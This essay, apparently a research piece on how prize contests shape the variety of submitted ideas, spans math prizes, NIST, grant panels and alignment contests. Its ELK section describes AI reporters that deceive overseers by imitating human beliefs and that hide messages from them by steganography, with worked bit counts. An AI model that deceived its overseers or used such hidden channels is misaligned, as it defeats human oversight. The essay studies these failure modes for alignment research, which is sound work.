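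The comparison with humans is rough. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes djbinder's figure of 88 top-300 problems that AI systems, or people working with them, resolved in 2026. With 88 results, a share of one-fifth has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so AI and human mathematicians could easily have the same tendency. OpenAI's collection is larger but has no comparison group of human attempts on the same problems.

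Sorting results into proofs and disproofs also takes judgment. Gowers gives the example of Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, the theorem disproves the claim that there are infinitely many odd exceptions. But nobody would call it a counterexample, because the difficulty is in showing that every large odd number has the property. Two people could therefore sort borderline results differently and get different proportions of proofs and disproofs.

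Still, the two counts agree closely, and a strong preference for disproofs would probably have shown up in both. Gowers looked at the best-known results from a few months, and the Riemann hypothesis has since been proved. OpenAI probably chose the forced problem more because of the Clay wording than because of any general weakness of AI at proving things.

### Paying for an unsolved problem

Sponsors have occasionally rewarded work that did not meet their conditions. In 1857 the French Academy of Sciences gave its prize for Fermat's Last Theorem to Ernst Kummer, who had proved it only for certain exponents and had not entered. His work introduced "ideal numbers", which became a foundation of modern algebra.

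The best-known case is the prize that King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway offered for his sixtieth birthday in January 1889. The Swedish mathematician Gösta Mittag-Leffler organised the contest and judged it with Karl Weierstrass and Charles Hermite. The first of four suggested questions was about bodies that attract one another by gravity, such as the Sun and planets. Entrants who chose it had to express the positions of any number of bodies as an infinite sum that would remain valid for all time, provided the bodies never collided.

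Henri Poincaré concentrated on a simplified case in which two large bodies orbit each other and a third is too light to affect them, and he developed new geometric methods for studying how the third body moves. The judges gave him the prize even though his memoir did not fully answer the prize question. Weierstrass acknowledged this, but thought that the memoir's publication would begin a new era in celestial mechanics.

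The memoir also contained a serious error, which all three judges had missed. Lars Edvard Phragmén, who was preparing it for publication, asked about some unclear passages, and while working on them Poincaré found that a different part of the argument was wrong. He had assumed that certain curves describing the third body's motion would join up neatly. In fact they can cross infinitely many times, which makes the motion extraordinarily complicated. Mittag-Leffler recalled the printed copies, and Poincaré paid for the reprint, which cost more than his prize of 2,500 crowns. The corrected version, published in 1890, contains the first mathematical description of what scientists now call chaos.

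A strict proof rule would have denied Poincaré the money because he had not solved the problem and because his proof was wrong. Karl Sundman, a Finnish mathematician who found an infinite sum of the required kind in work completed in 1912, would not have qualified either, because his sum covered only three bodies and left out one special case. The question asked about any number of bodies, and nobody found a sum for more than three until Qiudong Wang did around 1991. Sundman's sum is correct but almost useless for prediction. By one estimate, an astronomer would have to add up a number of terms that is about eight million digits long.

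King Oscar's prize is weak evidence that sponsors should routinely pay for impressive failures. Historians remember it because the judges' guess turned out well, and there is no comparable record of prizes for unsuccessful work that led nowhere. The judges were also three of the leading mathematicians in Europe, and they knew Poincaré's earlier work well enough to recognise him as the author of a supposedly anonymous entry.

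## What happens when a proposal must survive counterexamples?

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran ELK, an AI alignment contest that offered prizes for proposed training methods and used counterexamples to judge them. A counterexample was a description of an AI system on which a method would fail. Nobody had to build that system or show that it was likely to exist. To win a prize for a method, an entrant had to handle every counterexample the organisers had already described.

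The contest is useful evidence about the range of approaches because the organisers grouped most of the entries by the counterexamples that defeated them, which is close to grouping them by type of approach.

### The diamond in the vault

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting an AI model to report honestly what it knows when people can't check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault to explain the problem.

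The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to the owner. Some sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. The video would then look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

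To predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The owner therefore trains another component, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. But the owner can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the right answer.

Training could produce an honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. It translates what the predictor has inferred about the room into human terms. Training could also produce a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

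| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains cases like the top two rows, where both reporters give the same answers, so the data doesn't favour the honest one. If the people labelling the data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator even fits the data better, because it copies their mistakes.

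### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues work on the problem by playing a game with two roles. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can argue that the situation is inconsistent or implausible. If that fails, the builder has to propose something else.

A few rounds from their report show how this works:

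1. The builder suggests training the reporter on easy questions and hoping that it also answers hard ones honestly. The breaker describes the human simulator.
2. The builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that copies an ordinary onlooker would get these cases wrong. The breaker answers that the reporter could copy a very careful onlooker, who checks for every trick a human operator might use. It would still miss tricks that no human could think of.
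3. The builder uses AI assistants to teach people more about the world. The breaker answers that assistants able to explain everything the predictor knows might need far more computing power than the predictor itself. The researchers want a method that adds only a little to the cost of training.

The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. The situation has to be possible, but not probable. Many of the examples assume that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of facts linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues accept that real models will be messier, but think a good method shouldn't fail just because a model works this way.

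A counterexample in this game is less clear-cut than a mathematical disproof, which judges can verify by checking its steps. Someone has to decide whether an imagined AI system is coherent and whether the builder's objections to it are good enough. In the contest, the organisers made that decision, so they were both the breaker and the judge.

### What the contest paid for

The announcement, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, offered $5,000 to $50,000 per winning strategy. It said there was a large space of possible strategies and that the organisers had explored only a small fraction of it, so they had reason to expect variety. The rules pushed entrants in several directions:

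| Rule | Likely effect on the range of approaches |
|---|---|
| $5,000 for any strategy that handles all the existing counterexamples, so that breaking it would take a new one | Discourages ideas that fail for known reasons, but lets any number of people win with the same idea |
| $50,000 for a strategy the organisers had not considered, if it seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break | Widens it |
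| Sums in between for promising ideas they had already considered, new counterexamples and other useful contributions | Widens the kinds of contribution, but also pays for familiar ideas |
| If several people sent similar ideas, the organisers could publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries then had to handle | Widens it over time by closing off popular ideas |
| A higher bar for strategies that relied only on better training data | Narrows it |
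| Someone with several proposals would get at least the prize for the best one, but perhaps not much more | Slightly favours different ideas over variants of one idea |

The organisers set the higher bar because they suspected that better data could not solve the problem. They thought a solution would probably have to examine the model's structure as well as its behaviour. They may well be right, but they told entrants where to look before any work had started.

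The list of existing counterexamples also ruled out some obvious ideas, such as choosing the simplest reporter that fits the data. Entrants had to allow for a predictor so complicated, and so unlike human thinking, that translating its knowledge would be much harder than imitating a person. In that case, the simplest reporter would be the human simulator. Choosing the fastest reporter fails in much the same way.

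The $5,000 prize discouraged crowding less than an ordinary winner-takes-all prize would have. In the earlier two-approach example, a third entrant preferred B because the people on A would have to share the money. In the ELK contest, every successful entrant could collect the full $5,000, so approach A, with its 0.5 chance of working, would be worth $2,500 to each person however many people chose it, while approach B, with its 0.3 chance, would be worth $1,500.

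The $50,000 prize, by contrast, encouraged unusual ideas, since one with a better than 5 percent chance of winning it would be worth more than A. But the prize was only for ideas the organisers had not considered, and entrants could only guess which those were. Someone who wanted to be reasonably sure of winning something had good reason to aim for $5,000.

The rule about multiple proposals had the subtler effect of rewarding entrants who submitted two proposals for making them different. Suppose somebody has two ideas, each with a 50 percent chance of earning $5,000, but can collect only one prize. Submitting one idea is worth $2,500 on average. If both ideas would fail for the same reason, submitting the second adds nothing. If they succeed or fail independently, submitting the second adds $1,250, half as much as the first.

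### What people sent in

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. The organisers awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. The average prize was about $7,800, not far above the minimum, and nobody won $50,000.

Several entries contained ideas or counterexamples new to the organisers, but most explored approaches they had already considered. The organisers wrote that they had "underestimated how much convergence there would be" among the proposals. They grouped about 90 percent of the entries into families and gave the counterexamples that defeated each one.

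The organisers did not say how many entries belonged to each family, but they did list the prizewinners by family. Counting joint entries once gives 29 listings:

| Family | Basic idea | Listings |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to another AI | Reward the reporter if its answers help a second AI do some task | 16 |
| Limited access | Penalise the reporter for relying on too many parts of the predictor | 6 |
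| Sequence of reporters | Start with a simple predictor and update the reporter gradually as the predictor becomes more powerful | 3 |
| Compression | Shrink the predictor's state so that the reporter can answer questions but can't tell what a person would believe | 2 |
| Continuity | Penalise the reporter if its answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little | 1 |
| Causal interventions | Use the reporter to alter the predictor's state, then check whether the new answers make sense | 1 |

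More than half of the listings are in one family. The Herfindahl index is about 0.37, similar to what two or three equally popular families would give. This figure is not comparable with the much lower ones from the genomics contest, where experts sorted every program and made finer distinctions. The ELK list is also slightly incomplete, because the organisers did not always list people under every family in which they had an entry.

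The continuity proposal was to penalise sudden jumps in the answers. It was the only one of its kind on the list, and it seems to have done very well. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so a person watching sees nothing wrong. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened, but the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe.

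Sam Marks is the only person listed under continuity. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Marks received $20,000, the largest award in that round. The award was presumably for this idea, and no later prize was larger. The organisers therefore seem to have paid well for an unusual idea even though they could describe a predictor that would defeat it. For example, a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that greatly alters its meaning.

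### How "useful to another AI" won so often

The most common winning idea began as an attempt to fix a weaker one. If two videos look the same but the diamond is safe in only one of them, the human simulator has to give the same answer for both, while the direct translator can tell them apart. An entrant might therefore reward the reporter for giving answers that vary with the predictor's internal state.

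This kind of proposal fails because a dishonest reporter can vary its answers, using the predictor's state to pick at random one of the many situations that would fit the video and then describing that situation. The organisers had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind received only an honourable mention.

The natural fix is to require that the answers be useful as well as varied. In the most common version, a second AI sees the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's internal state. True answers should help it far more than random ones. Other entrants had the second AI predict future footage, attack the sensors, or defend them.

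But the two AIs can communicate through steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. If the reporter has four ways of saying yes, its choice of wording carries two bits of information, and 100 such answers carry 200 bits, whether or not the answers are true. The reporter can also hide a message in its answers to questions that people can't judge. With 20 yes-or-no questions of this kind, it can send any of about a million messages.

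The Alignment Research Center thought these channels were almost always available, so this counterexample required no real new assumption about the world. Proposals that the counterexample could defeat earned $1,000.

Many entrants tried to prevent this problem. One especially common remedy was to remove any choice of wording, for instance by allowing only very short answers. Another was to require the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately.

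To defeat these versions, the organisers needed a reporter that hides its message in a complete and consistent false story. The story could include details that the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. An entrant could ban questions about the Moon, but possible tampering also leaves many relevant details open, including whether any tampering took place. The organisers weren't sure a reporter could do this efficiently. Because they had to assume it could, the proposals qualified for at least $5,000.

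Two people with the same basic idea could therefore earn $1,000 or $5,000, depending on whether they had blocked the simple codes. This sensibly rewarded careful thinking and plausibly improved the entries, but it rewarded refinements within a family of ideas, much as the Netflix Prize rewarded better versions of matrix factorization.

The rule also compared each entry with a public list of old counterexamples, not with the other entries. The organisers learned something about the problem from the first proposal that only the harder steganography counterexample could defeat. They probably learned much less from the sixteenth, but it could still win a prize if that counterexample wasn't yet on the list. In the Caltech class, by contrast, a copied model earned almost nothing.

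The organisers had allowed themselves to deal with this by publishing a popular idea with its counterexample and making later entrants handle it. By the end of the first round, whose entries closed in mid-January, they had judged 30 proposals from 25 people. One of that round's winners, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, appears in the final list under "useful to another AI", so they had probably seen that idea a month before the deadline. But they announced that they would release summaries and counterexamples only after the contest closed, so later entrants had little chance to find out that the idea was already popular.

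Publishing the counterexample in January would have denied a chance of a prize to people who were halfway through writing up the same idea, and some might have given up. It would also have encouraged people to submit half-finished ideas early. A sponsor who cares mainly about variety might accept these drawbacks, but one who wants newcomers to work through the problem for themselves might not.

### Why were so many entries alike?

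The counterexample rule probably wasn't the main reason the submissions were alike, since many people proposed ideas from the families it ruled out. The organisers received numerous proposals to use AI assistants to produce better training data, although they had warned that such ideas would face a higher bar. Other people suggested extra sensors or sensors that were harder to tamper with, although Christiano and colleagues had explained at the start of their report why they didn't want to rely on those. The rule probably did more to make the winners alike.

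The long report that entrants read is another possible cause. It contained many strategies, and some proposals clearly extended them. For example, one strategy was to penalise a reporter that relies on the later stages of the predictor's calculations, and several entrants found other ways to use this idea. Two other entrants extended a suggestion about penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. However, the Alignment Research Center mentions no such starting point for the most common winning idea, "useful to another AI", so copying from the report doesn't obviously explain it.

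The report could have influenced entrants without supplying the idea. It described the problem as a choice between a direct translator and a human simulator, so entrants looked for differences between the two, and there may not be many. The direct translator's answers contain more information about the world, draw on different parts of the predictor, and change more smoothly. Each of these differences leads quite directly to one of the winning families of proposals.

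The organisers had already thought of most of the approaches that entrants submitted. They had been working on the problem for about nine months by then, but entrants couldn't see their unpublished notes, so the problem itself is a likely reason that both groups reached many of the same ideas. One entrant proposed a reporter that would pass instructions between the part of the AI that plans and the part that acts, and later remarked that the idea was hardly different from "useful to another AI".

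But many entrants had spoken to each other. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, who was on the Alignment Research Center's board, encouraged members of the effective altruism community to enter, partly to help the organisers find people to hire. A participant who had recently moved to Berkeley recalled weekend retreats on ELK and people discussing their strategies over lunch and dinner. This participant had some sympathy for the view that ELK had reduced independent thinking about alignment.

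There is also direct evidence that one person's idea influenced another's. When the organisers announced the contest, they also gave four people retroactive prizes for existing proposals. One of the four wrote in a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that reading a comment by Scott Viteri had roughly doubled their chance of having the winning idea. The prizewinner suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money. Viteri later won $10,000 for a separate proposal.

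Some of the convergence may also have come from how the organisers sorted proposals into families. One entrant proposed training a model to work backwards from a question and answer to the predictor's internal state, then choosing the answer that made the actual state most likely. The organisers put this in the "useful to another AI" family. The entrant objected that steganography wouldn't defeat it, because the model would have no incentive to send a hidden message. After a long exchange, the organiser realised he had been looking at a different submission by the same person. He agreed that the idea seemed more promising than the versions steganography could defeat, and suggested another possible counterexample that he hadn't fully worked out.

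The organisers had 197 proposals to read in a few weeks and probably put others in the wrong category. They said they had made many fuzzy judgments and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Someone who has spent months on a problem may also be quick to see a familiar idea in an unclear proposal. Still, sorting errors seem unlikely to explain most of the similarity, since entrants who knew their own proposals well also noticed it.

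The problem and the way the report described it look like the most important causes, with the social connections between entrants adding to their effect. The contest can't show how much each contributed, because nearly everyone who entered had presumably read the same report. A sponsor could find out by assigning entrants at random, as in the genomics contest, and giving half of them a two-page statement of the problem and the other half a full report with all the known strategies. Entrants with the short statement would probably send in more ideas that fail for known reasons, but also might send in some that the full report would have discouraged.

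### Does worst-case judging exclude good ideas?

After the results came out, Mark Xu, one of the report's three authors, estimated perhaps a one in three chance of finding a solution that works in the worst case. He thought the organisers were unlikely to make the problem easier until they found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental obstacle. A commenter replied that this was a mistake because it "locks out the most promising directions".

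The reader argues that because the training data can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, a method can choose between them only by assuming something about how the predictor is built. But a breaker who can imagine any predictor can always choose one that violates the assumption. For example, the continuity proposal might work well if real predictors represent the world smoothly, even though a hypothetical predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences defeats it.

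Christiano and colleagues argue for studying the worst case because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI becomes more capable than people, with little warning and little time to find another. They also think the worst case may be easier to study, because researchers can test an idea against a simple imagined example in an afternoon instead of waiting for an experiment.

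This is a reasonable defence of the method for research by a small team. It is less convincing for judging a contest, because the method gives no credit for how likely an idea is to work. The participant from Berkeley made a similar point and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduced the chance of an AI system going wrong.

Partial solutions can also be more useful in combination. In a discussion of the report, an early reader asked why the organisers expected a combination of imperfect methods to help. The reply was that in practice a developer could train many reporters with different methods and see whether any of them reported tampering. Suppose three methods each have a 40 percent chance of producing an honest reporter. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. If all three belong to the same family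 and fail together, the chance stays at 40 percent. In the builder and breaker game, each of the three methods would lose as soon as the breaker described a case in which it failed.

The contest was more forgiving than the game because a proposal could win by requiring a new counterexample, even if it didn't solve the problem. This is why continuity could earn a prize. The objection therefore applies mostly to ideas that might work on real systems but fail in a case already on the list. The organisers acknowledged that many interesting submissions didn't win prizes for this reason, and warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

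### A contest for teaching

The Alignment Research Center paid $274,000 mostly for ideas it had already had. Many sponsors would be disappointed by that, but the Center's rules described helping people understand the problem well enough to contribute as a major purpose, and explicitly did not limit the prizes to new ideas. Someone who independently rediscovers an idea that the organisers spent weeks on has shown the ability they were looking for in a new colleague.

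Karnofsky was not eligible for a prize, but he submitted proposals that would otherwise have earned $15,000. He estimated he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. He didn't think he had found anything that would substantially advance alignment, but he had understood the report well enough to argue with its details, which had been his goal.

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center wrote that its earlier prizes had "either been more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". The new contest ranks entries by a measured score and also offers a prize for ideas. The ELK contest fits the pedagogical description well. The Center's *Matrix completion prize results* describes a more conventional contest, which asked for solutions to two mathematical problems. Nobody solved either completely, and the organisers paid $500 each for a solution to a related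 problem, an analysis, and a proof that linked the question to a known quantity.

Because the ELK contest was meant to teach, it is weaker evidence about the general effects of a counterexample rule. People who enter to learn how an organisation thinks will study its report closely and try to think the same way. A sponsor who used the same rule to look for unfamiliar ideas, and advertised the contest to people outside the field, might receive a wider range of proposals.

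### Cryptography's version of the rule

Cryptographers have used a similar rule for decades. A designer publishes a scheme, other researchers try to break it, and people come to trust the scheme if those attempts fail. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new digital signature schemes that would resist attack by a quantum computer. A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. NIST offered no prize money, but governments and companies around the world could adopt a successful designer's scheme.

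NIST had just selected three signature schemes, and two of them relied on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A single mathematical discovery might have broken both. NIST therefore asked mainly for schemes that didn't use structured lattices, and said any new lattice scheme would have to be substantially better than the ones it already had. Of the 40 schemes that entered the first round in 2023, only seven used lattices, and the rest relied on several other kinds of mathematical problem.

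The ELK organisers similarly set a higher bar for ideas about better data, but they did so because they expected those ideas to fail. NIST discouraged a family of approaches because it already had good examples and wanted protection in case they failed together. NIST's reason is better for a sponsor who wants variety, because it doesn't depend on the sponsor knowing which approach is right.

The contests also differed in who tried to break the proposals. Anyone could attack a NIST candidate, and others could check the attack by running it or following the mathematics. Outside researchers broke several of the schemes within weeks. In the ELK contest, the judges supplied most of the counterexamples, so an idea they misunderstood could fail without anyone else looking at it.

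Surviving attack shows only that the attackers so far have failed. HAWK, a lattice scheme that cleared NIST's higher bar for further study, had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that one of its AI models had found an attack on HAWK. The designers withdrew the scheme the same month, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The other 13 candidates in NIST's second round were not lattice schemes.

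## Do rubrics and expert panels favour familiar ideas?

Many alignment proposals can't fail as clearly as HAWK did, because they are about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Sponsors therefore ask experts to pick the best entries, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria).

A panel can end up with familiar ideas if judges give new ideas lower marks than they deserve and so turn down unusual entries. This can also happen if entrants guess what the judges like and write that, so nobody submits unusual entries in the first place.

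### How medical researchers scored new ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for bias in scoring at an American medical school. They redesigned the first stage of a grant competition, which asked for research ideas on diseases of the hormone system and attracted 150 proposals of about six pages each. The top 12 won $2,500 each and had a better chance of later sharing $1 million in research grants.

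The judges were 142 researchers at the school. Each scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The experimenters randomly assigned about 14 judges to each proposal and kept authors and judges anonymous to each other.

To measure novelty, a professional librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers then searched the medical literature for every pair of keywords in a proposal (12 keywords make 66 pairs). They rated a proposal as more novel if more of its pairs had never appeared together in a paper.

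After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and features such as length, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, with a margin of error of about 1.25 points either way. This figure is misleading because it assumes a straight-line relationship, when scores actually rose with novelty at the low end and most of the fall was among the most novel fifth of proposals. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), a study of panels that choose research and development projects, argues for the same pattern, in which some novelty attracts more funding but panels find too much hard to appreciate and select against it.

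Even a small penalty matters when few people win. I estimate from the published variation in scores that the proposals' average scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

If those averages follow a bell curve, a typical proposal had an 8 percent chance of reaching the top 12. An equally good proposal that lost one point for being unfamiliar would have had about a 1.5 percent chance.

It is less certain that the judges were wrong. The experimenters could randomise which judges scored each proposal, but not how novel the proposal was, and the adjusted comparison covers only the 689 scores given to proposals from inside the school. Boudreau and colleagues accept that very novel proposals may have worse prospects on average. If so, judges are right to give them low marks for likely impact. The sponsor may still want some risky proposals among its 12 winners, because one great success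 could be worth more than several modest ones.

Scores for the novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for ordinary ones, which suggests that the judges either missed the novel proposals' potential or gave it little weight. If they had taken it into account, they would probably have disagreed more, with some giving very high marks and others very low ones.

### Do outside judges help?

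Specialists at the medical school gave lower scores to work close to their own, contrary to the common worry that they favour it. Judges who had published on hormone diseases scored proposals 0.37 points lower on average than those who hadn't. In the strictest analysis across all the judges, scores were 0.86 points higher when a proposal was most distant from a judge's publications than when it matched them most closely. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that distance raised the scores. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults.

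Outsiders generally gave higher scores than specialists, but the gap was no larger for novel proposals. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so replacing the specialists with outsiders would probably not have helped the most novel entries.

*Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) examined how 354 evaluators assessed 101 entries in a NASA contest to design a robotic arm. Evaluators whose expertise spanned several relevant fields gave higher marks for novelty than specialists in one field did, and similar marks for feasibility. Those from neighbouring fields gave higher marks for both. The choice of judges therefore affects how original an entry seems, though the higher marks for novelty don't show that the broader experts were right.

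The evaluators' comments suggested that they first asked whether a design could work and only then considered how good it might become. The study recommends dividing the work the same way, with specialists screening the entries and broader experts looking for potential among the rest. This saves time, but the broader experts never see what the specialists reject. A sponsor who wants variety could let the broader experts read a sample of the rejected entries and bring some back.

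### Writing for the judge

Anticipation is harder to study because a researcher has to change who entrants think will judge them and see whether the entries change. Bol, LaViers and Sandvik did this in *The Creativity Contest* using Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks such as filling in surveys. They invited 941 experienced workers to suggest new "attention checks", the questions that catch survey-takers who aren't reading properly.

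The researchers told half of the workers that fellow workers would judge the ideas, and the other half that the judges would be people who commission surveys, the closest equivalent to managers on the site. All the workers knew that judges would consider novelty and usefulness. Over a week, 228 people submitted 527 ideas.

Workers and managers then both scored ideas from every group, regardless of which judges the entrants had expected. Because the same people scored both sets of ideas, any difference in scores between ideas written for managers and ideas written for workers must come from the ideas themselves or from who chose to enter.

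The ideas written for managers were more useful, so entrants had apparently guessed that managers would value usefulness. They were right, since managers gave usefulness 2.7 to 4.2 times as much weight as workers did when judging an idea's overall creativity.

People who expected fellow workers to judge their ideas submitted more of them, 308 against 219. The published version of the study, *Creativity Contests* (2023), reports that these ideas were also more creative. The working paper found no effect on novelty, but *The Trouble With Your Innovation Contests*, the researchers' account of their final results in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that people wrote more novel ideas for their peers. The finding on usefulness is better supported because it appears in both the working paper and the later account.

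The experiment also compared one prize of $100 with ten prizes of $10. Having more prizes made the ideas less creative and didn't increase overall participation, though older people and women sent in more ideas.

Bol and colleagues' experiment shows that people change what they emphasise depending on who they expect to judge their ideas. It does not show that the range of approaches narrows, because the researchers did not group the ideas by approach. The task was also small, with no idea longer than 750 characters. Someone planning months of alignment research has more reason to consider the judges' views, and often more information about them, because many prominent alignment researchers have published their opinions for years.

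Entrants can tailor their ideas to what they expect the judges to favour, even if the judges don't see entrants' names. Hiding the judges' names from entrants might reduce this, but people may not trust an anonymous panel to award a large prize.

### The AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize had almost no rubric. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, asked for novel ideas about alignment, posted publicly and of any length, and said that they would judge entries "subjectively". The final decision belonged to Paul Christiano, who provided the money and later co-wrote the ELK report. The prize ran for four rounds:

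| Round | Entries | Prizes | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, late 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2, early 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3, spring 2018 | From 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4, late 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

Some of the losing entries from the first round are still visible, because many entrants posted links in the comments under the announcement, and they look varied. One person proposed raising AI agents in a simulated world and releasing only the kindest. Another wanted AI systems to keep things in balance, as a body regulates its temperature, instead of maximising anything.

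The winners leaned more towards theory. *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) lists Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways optimising for a measure can go wrong as the first-prize winner. Other winners wrote about proving performance guarantees for AI agents that learn goals from one another, and about which theories of rational choice an AI system would pick up from its training. But the judges didn't insist on agreement. They paid John Maxwell $2,000 because they found the philosophical ideas behind his proposal intriguing, although they said they "aren't fans" of the proposal overall.

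Some commenters seemed to be anticipating what the judges wanted. One entrant apologised that a post was probably not of the quality Christiano wanted. A reader suggested that the organisers list existing articles they would have rewarded, but warned that if these were too similar, the entries might be as well. After the first round, another reader advised people to study the winning entries in detail, which is sensible for anyone who wants to win but would also tend to make later entries more like earlier winners.

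Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner won or shared 8 of the 17 prizes. In the comments on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019), one participant guessed that about 30 newcomers had tried early on and given up because the winning entries were so polished. Another had stopped thinking about the prize because the winners seemed to be established people who would have done the work anyway.

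These complaints are more about professional standards than about agreement with the judges. But if high standards drive away newcomers, the contest loses their ideas. Turner, one of the repeat winners, was partly an exception, because he had developed his first winning idea in his spare time while doing research on molecule design. The organisers had other explanations for the decline, including that the prizes were small and the contest was no longer new.

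The loose rule allowed kinds of work that a stricter one would have excluded. Kosoy was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, but thought the prize suited an essay explaining a whole research programme. The essay, which would have earned nothing under a rule requiring proofs, won first prize in round three.

### AI Alignment Awards

AI Alignment Awards ran two contests with a May 2023 deadline, on problems that alignment researchers had already defined. The first was on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The second was on the shutdown problem, or how to ensure that a powerful AI system lets people switch it off. Entries were only 500 words long, and the organisers especially wanted to hear from people new to the field.

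A reader found a scoring rubric in the official rules. The organisers replied that they had posted an old version by mistake and replaced it, so it may not be the one the judges used, but it shows how a reasonable rubric can favour insiders:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Understanding of a core problem | 25% |
| Explaining how the proposal addresses that problem or otherwise advances the field | 50% |
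| Explaining the proposal's limitations | 25% |

The criteria don't include originality. Under these rules, students would have screened the entries and sent those that scored at least 85 out of 100 to the senior judges. Suppose a newcomer from another field has an excellent idea that earns 48 out of 50, but doesn't know the alignment literature and gets 18 out of 25 on each of the other two criteria. The total is 84, so the senior judges never see the entry. An insider with full marks for understanding and limitations would reach them with only 35 out of 50 for the idea.

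The real judges also valued understanding. In the comments published with the results, John Wentworth wrote that Thane Ruthenis's proposal "isn't particularly promising", as Ruthenis had recognised, but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. It won $11,000. Rewarding understanding makes sense in a contest meant to find new researchers, but it also teaches entrants who read the comment that the judges will pay well for seeing the problem as they do.

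People had complained about the panel before the contest closed. A machine-learning researcher counted one first-author paper at a top conference among its four members, and thought academics would conclude that no senior researcher took the subject seriously. Someone who had worked on the shutdown problem associated two of the judges with the belief that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat less radical proposals. This person also thought the technical side of the problem was mostly solved, and wanted essays on how to make companies use the solutions.

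The organisers answered that they had chosen people who had thought hard about these problems, and that few such people existed. They agreed that precise criteria and a more diverse panel would be better, other things being equal, but didn't think anyone had defined the problems precisely enough for exact scoring.

The contests received 118 submissions, and seven won prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. The two largest awards for the shutdown problem went to Elliott Thornley and Maximilian Snyder, who both proved that an AI agent cannot satisfy certain sets of attractive conditions together. Nate Soares, who wrote the judges' comments on both entries, was the first author of the 2015 paper that introduced the problem using similar theorems. The organisers had also asked for proposals that addressed the challenges in that paper. People who worked in the style of the original paper clearly did well,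 though Thornley's and Snyder's results may well have been the best entries.

The other winners fit the complaint less well. One was an experimental paper that used language models to write tests for other language models, which is ordinary machine-learning research. One of its authors, Ethan Perez, had advised the contest and took no money. Another winner suggested making an AI system expect to learn something useful from being shut down. Without the losing entries, we can't tell whether the panel turned down more conventional work or whether the people who do such work never entered.

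### Asking for disagreement

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted entries that might change its mind. According to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), Open Philanthropy was looking for new considerations about when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The contest received 135 submissions and awarded prizes of $25,000 to $50,000.

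The judges don't appear to have rewarded agreement, since both first prizes went to sceptical essays. One argued from interest rates that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI in the next few decades. The other argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI system's abilities to suddenly outpace its alignment.

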